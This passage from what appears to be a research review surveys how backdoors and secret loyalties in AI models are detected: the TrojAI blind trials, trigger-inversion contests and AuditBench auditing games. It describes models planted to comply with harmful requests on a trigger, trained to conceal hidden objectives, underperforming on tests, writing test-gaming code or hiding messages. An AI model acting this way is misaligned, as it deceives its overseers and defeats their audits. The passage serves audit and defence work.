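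They did run that control on their own five models, which misbehave only when the system prompt implies that nobody will review the answers. They trained each model on examples of all five behaviours, letting only 5% of the weights change. Four of the models learned their own behaviour almost as fully as in unrestricted training, but not the other behaviours. The fifth had a habit of leaving long tasks unfinished. None of the models learned that habit well at 5%, not even the fifth, so a tester who used only that setting would have missed the habit.

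Two tests on released models used unrelated behaviours in the same way. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several failed attempts at a problem. When training could change 5% of the adjustable weights, the model's R was 0.89 for distress and zero for answering in Greek or constantly mentioning birds. Gemma scored 15 out of 100 for distress before the training, but R is still about 0.83 after subtracting 15 from both scores.

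The other test is more convincing because its results can be checked against an earlier search by a different group. That search found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran. About a million attempts failed to make the model lash out at the user, and about 920,000 failed to make it recommend hard drugs. At 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviors. But R reached 0.24 for lashing out at 10%, and 0.11 for recommending drugs at 15%. A tester with no other results to compare them with might take either figure for a weak sign of something hidden.

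That is why the lack of miss and false-alarm rates matters. Kane and colleagues don't propose a fixed cut-off either, so the tester has to judge whether two learning curves are far enough apart.

The method takes little enough computing that a tester could check a fairly long list of possible principals. Runs on the 8-billion-parameter models took about 18 minutes each on average. Testing 25 principals at seven values of p, on both the suspect model and a clean one, would take 350 runs, or roughly 100 hours on a single processor. Runs on a leading company's model would take far more computing. If the method wrongly flagged 5% of clean cases, a list of 25 would produce about one false lead, and a list of 2,000 about 100.

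## Blind contests and auditing exercises

The researchers who built most of the detectors described so far also tested them, often on models they had tampered with themselves. Even an honest team can overestimate its detector this way. Suppose a team has five tampered models and five clean ones, and tries 20 settings of a detector that is really just guessing. Each setting has about a 5% chance of classifying at least eight of the ten models correctly. If the settings are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is about two in three. The team could then report 80% accuracy for a detector that would be right only half the time on new models.

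In a blind trial, someone else tampers with some of the models, and the detector's developers don't know which ones or how. They can't adjust the settings to fit the answers, so a good score is much stronger evidence that the detector works.

### TrojAI and its hidden models

The largest blind trial is TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its test staff built 19,264 models, about half of them tampered with, for tasks ranging from recognising road signs to spotting malware. The largest model had 9 billion parameters.

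*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the trials worked. Teams developed their detectors on a published set of labelled models, then sent the software to the US standards agency, NIST, which ran it offline on hidden models. The organisers did not send the hidden models to the teams because people might have examined them by hand. NIST also kept a separate "holdout" set, because teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and might gradually learn about the hidden models from their scores.

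The results show why hidden models are necessary. In one image-recognition round, three entries from one team did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next entry did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and was its first to pass the round's threshold. Scores on the main hidden set weren't noticeably better than scores on the holdout set, so teams don't seem to have learned much about the main hidden set by resubmitting.

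Many detectors also failed on slightly different models. When the evaluators tested detectors from three image-recognition rounds on models from the other rounds, one team's entries did well on models from their own round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors generalised better with each round. Auditors should therefore be wary of a detector that has worked on only one kind of model, even in a blind trial.

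### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

The programme produced two main ways of finding tampered models. One was trigger inversion, which several of the scanners described earlier use. The other was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model.

A simple version works on the last layer of a classifier, which has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger has to make the classifier label any picture a "speed limit" sign, the row for that answer tends to build up unusually large positive weights. The tester adds up each row and looks for an outlier. Suppose the sums are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 25. The gap between the two largest sums is 14 and the full range is 16, a ratio of 0.875. In Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for outliers, a ratio above 0.71 is significant at the 5% level for five values, so the tester would suspect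 the fifth answer.

More general versions calculate many statistics for every layer and train a second program to tell clean models from tampered ones. Training requires a collection of models already known to be clean or tampered. Once trained, the program is fast, and in several rounds this approach did about as well as any other. One such method had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in a malware round and 0.95 in a round with models that answer questions about a text. But it scored only 0.75 in an object-detection round where trigger inversion scored 0.93.

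Weight analysis works less well on larger models, where a backdoor can consist of many small weight changes. It works better on fine-tuned models than on models trained from scratch, because the tester can compare their weights with the original model's. At best, it gives a probability that something is wrong. Trigger inversion takes far more computation but may recover a trigger that the tester can try out. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially for the larger models in later rounds.

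### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained classifier makes consistent mistakes that can look like a planted behaviour, and a carefully chosen patch can fool even a good, clean classifier. The organisers tried to make their models accurate and robust so that detectors would have to find the tampering itself, but they admit these problems persisted.

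Models can also acquire something very like a backdoor by accident. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and anyone who notices can exploit this. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". An attacker can use a natural trojan just as well as a planted one, so a developer has reason to fix both. But an investigator looking for a culprit has to know whether the trojan was planted, and may not be able to tell from the trigger alone.

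The evaluators also studied backdoors that work only some of the time, in question-answering models and in language models that generate open-ended text. Unreliable backdoors are less useful to an attacker, but they may be harder to find. In its developers' own tests, BAIT, the scanner that reconstructs a planted output, missed two models whose backdoors worked about half the time.

### A perfect score and a bleak verdict

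BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the 12 hidden language models of TrojAI's round 19, and again on a revised version of the round, on the first attempt and without adjustment. The final report says that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", which conflicts with BAIT's results less than it seems to.

The test was small, with only twelve models. If six were tampered with, random scores would rank all six above the clean models only once in 924 attempts, so BAIT's perfect score is unlikely to be luck. But a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.9 would get a perfect score about one time in five, assuming its scores follow bell curves. The second perfect score makes a true ROC-AUC as low as 0.9 less likely.

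The round also suited BAIT unusually well. The organisers had trained each model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and later concluded that this made the backdoors very easy to detect. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would always complete the phrase when given only "mercury", because it had seen the phrase so often during the tampering. BAIT exploits the same weakness in the planted response, where the first word leads the model to produce the second. A rival entry from the research institute SRI International also had a ROC-AUC of 1.00.

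The pessimistic verdict is too sweeping for backdoors with a fixed output. One reason given for it is the enormous number of possible inputs, but BAIT avoids that problem because it doesn't search for the trigger. The other reason is that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The verdict is much more plausible for a loyalty when neither the trigger nor the output has fixed wording.

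The organisers partly tested this harder case in a later round, which had 136 hidden models. The triggers were still fixed words or phrases, but the planted behaviour varied. A tampered model would answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product related to it. It could also make up advertisements that weren't in its training data. A method that looks for one predictable sentence should struggle with this. The final report's table of trigger-inversion scores covers 17 rounds but not this one, so BAIT's perfect score is little evidence of how well it handles planted behaviour that varies.

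Repairing language models proved difficult too. In a separate round, teams had to remove backdoors without damaging the model. Each entry's score was the fractional drop in the backdoor's success rate multiplied by the fraction of the model's general ability that remained, so a perfect repair would score 1. On the leaderboard in December 2024, the best entry had 0.52, and NIST's example program had 0.45.

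### The 2023 contest: strings that work but aren't the trigger

Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge knew that the models had been tampered with and had to find the triggers, whereas TrojAI's entrants had to say whether a model had been tampered with. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), who took part, describe the contest in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. The organisers had planted 1,000 triggers in each of two models, ten for each of 100 planted outputs. Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

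The contest used two scores, both from 0 to 1. One measured how closely the model's response to the entrant's strings matched the planted output. The other, called recall, measured how closely the strings matched the real triggers. For each real trigger, the organisers took the entrant's closest guess and scored the overlap in short runs of words, then averaged the results.

The winning team could make the model produce almost any planted output on demand, and scored 0.987 on that measure. But its strings hardly resembled the planted triggers, and scored 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because short phrases share some words by chance.

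This happened because the real triggers weren't the best way to produce the outputs. When researchers started a search from a real trigger and changed one token at a time, they could easily find a string that worked better. A search that selects the most effective string therefore won't necessarily stop at the real trigger. The organisers planted the triggers more tightly in the models for the final phase, but this only partly solved the problem.

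One team noticed that starting from a known trigger made it much faster to find a working string for a different output, even when the two had nothing obvious in common. A tester who finds one trigger in a model could use it as a starting point for finding others.

### The 2024 contest: comparing sibling models

A contest held the following year used a more dangerous kind of backdoor. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of LLaMA-2, each with 7 billion parameters and a different secret string. Adding the string to any harmful request made the model comply. Entrants knew this and had a separate model that scored how safe each answer was. For each of the five models, they had to find the string that made its answers as harmful as possible.

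Twelve teams entered. The table adds up the average safety scores for the five models, so a lower total means more harmful answers.

| String added to each request | Total safety score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's strings | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's strings | −29.7 |
| Winning team's strings | −33.4 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

Krystof Mitka, who placed second, recovered one trigger exactly ("ILoveAppleJuice") and another except for its exclamation mark. On the model with the first trigger, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and produced even more harmful answers.

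Both entries relied on the five models having come from the same original and differing mainly in their triggers, an advantage a real tester would seldom have. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and training on a trigger shifts the numbers for the trigger's tokens. By comparing these numbers across the five models, the winning team cut the candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. Sixty-two tokens can form about 900 million five-token strings, compared with more than 10²² for the full vocabulary.

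Mitka also had help from the organisers, who had announced that some triggers were readable English. The comparison had turned up "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and from these he guessed the rest of "GlobalWarmingIsReal". It also helped that a quarter of the training data was poisoned, although Rando and colleagues say that 5% is enough for this kind of backdoor. A tester who has only the original model could make a similar comparison, but it would also show changes from harmless fine-tuning.

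### What a working string is worth

A string that produces the planted output is dangerous even if nobody planted that string, because someone else could find it too. A developer would want to know about it before release. A tester who only needs to decide whether to hold a model back may not need to find the exact trigger.

Finding a string that makes a model misbehave does not by itself show that someone tampered with the model, because a determined search can make many clean models say things they shouldn't. Neither contest included clean models for comparison. In the 2024 contest, random strings lowered one model's average safety score from 2.78 to −0.50, though the planted trigger lowered it to about −12. A tester should run the same search on a clean model and see whether getting the same result takes much more effort.

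A developer who tries to repair the model by blocking the string that a search found may leave the real trigger working. In the experiments that trained models to name their own triggers, training against strings from a gradient-based search left the real triggers largely effective. If the real trigger was a person's name, an investigator who found only a meaningless string with the same effect could not learn from it who the target was.

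Later methods, such as BAIT and the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, have made progress mostly by using other information in the model. Li and colleagues did recover most of their planted triggers by searching for them, but only in models that choose from a short list of answers.

Finding an exact trigger from the planted output alone is still hard. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) revisited the 2023 contest and concluded that its results cast doubt on reverse engineering as a reliable way to audit models. A later contest, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), posed much the same problem using models that write code, with tens of secret triggers of up to ten tokens each.

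### Auditing games

In an auditing game, auditors try to work out what is wrong with a model without being given the planted output. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. They had trained the model to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. In another game that year, auditors who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

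People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, instead uses an automated investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed. The benchmark covers 14 behaviours, with four versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, trained for each. The researchers planted the behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

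The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length, then makes ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeds if any is right. This standard is generous because a real auditor would also have to look into the other nine guesses.

Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in almost any conversation. At least eight depend on a particular situation or user:

| What the model does | When it does it |
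|---|---|
| Gives only positive feedback | The user is an Anthropic researcher |
| Favours Russia's interests | The conversation is about policy |
| Argues against regulating AI | The conversation is about a specific law |
| Withholds information | The user might harm animals |
| Invents sources | The user asks for sources on AI safety |
| Writes code that only passes the given tests | The problem is impossible |
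| Adds flaws that let an AI cheat its own training | The user wants code that scores an AI's behaviour |
| Hides messages about AI welfare | The model thinks it is producing training data |

### How the conditional behaviours fared

The first behaviour in the table is the closest these trials came to a person-specific trigger. The investigator rarely found it through ordinary conversation, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. It did much better with a tool that had the target model write the user's side of many varied conversations. The model repeatedly wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

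Lamerton and Roger's auditors got nothing from the same approach until they knew the politician's name, perhaps because they collected fewer answers. This tool could produce 100 at a time from different starting points. AuditBench's models may also reveal more, because half of the conversations used to plant a behaviour demonstrated it. A model that imitates its training data should therefore often produce the right kind of user.

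There is much less evidence about the secret loyalty to Russia. Sheshadri and colleagues say that every Llama model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original did, so this version should be a better test than the smaller Qwen version, which failed Kane and colleagues' screening. But they don't discuss how often the investigator found the loyalty. Averaged over all behaviours and tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. A subtle political preference could well be harder to find than the average behaviour.

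The loyalty was also one of six behaviours the researchers had used to develop their tools, so any success on it would be only partly blind. The same is true of the opposition to AI regulation. On one version of that model, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs at first, in 8 with a tool that lists active features inside the model, and in 15 with a tool that writes the start of the model's answers. The favouritism towards Anthropic researchers wasn't among the six, so that result is more convincing.

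### Good tools that didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools produced useful evidence when tested separately, but giving the tools to the investigator made little difference. The table shows how often the investigator found the planted behaviour across all the models.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
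| Writing the user's side, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

One reason is that the investigator often didn't make good use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. When it could write the opening words of the model's answers, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved this by producing a large batch of varied prompts at once.

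Some tools also distracted the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it went on to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults, which the investigator wasted time following up.

Even good evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right conclusion. On the model that wrote code only to pass the given tests, one tool picked out features related to programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for that kind of cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late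 2026, so these failures may become less common with better investigators.

However, the tools helped little on the hardest models. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour in these models with example conversations and used the stronger method to train them not to confess. The investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with ordinary conversation, and the best tool raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

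Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a mistake in the training data had made some models write the user's next message after finishing an answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If such a mistake went unnoticed, a detector could score well by picking up its side effects instead of the planted behaviour, much as TrojAI's detectors sometimes reacted to poor training.

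### What the trials leave out

None of these trials used a trigger tied to one particular person:

| Trial | Clean models included | Planted behaviour known in advance | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI's language-model rounds | Yes | Only the general kind | Words and phrases |
| 2023 contest | No | Yes | Fixed strings |
| 2024 contest | No | Yes | Fixed strings |
| AuditBench | No | No | Situations and one group of users |

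Only TrojAI included clean models, so only its scores account for false alarms. AuditBench has the most realistic triggers, but every model in it has something to find, so its results can't be used to estimate how often an investigator would wrongly flag a clean model. It also has no password triggers. Alamerton's challenge is a blind test for a possible loyalty, but it has only one model.

A better contest would hide models loyal to different people among clean ones, and give entrants only a list of possible principals. Even a small contest would be informative. With 25 names on the list, an entrant guessing at random would have a 4% chance of naming the right principal for any one loyal model, and only about a 1.5% chance of doing so for two or more of five.
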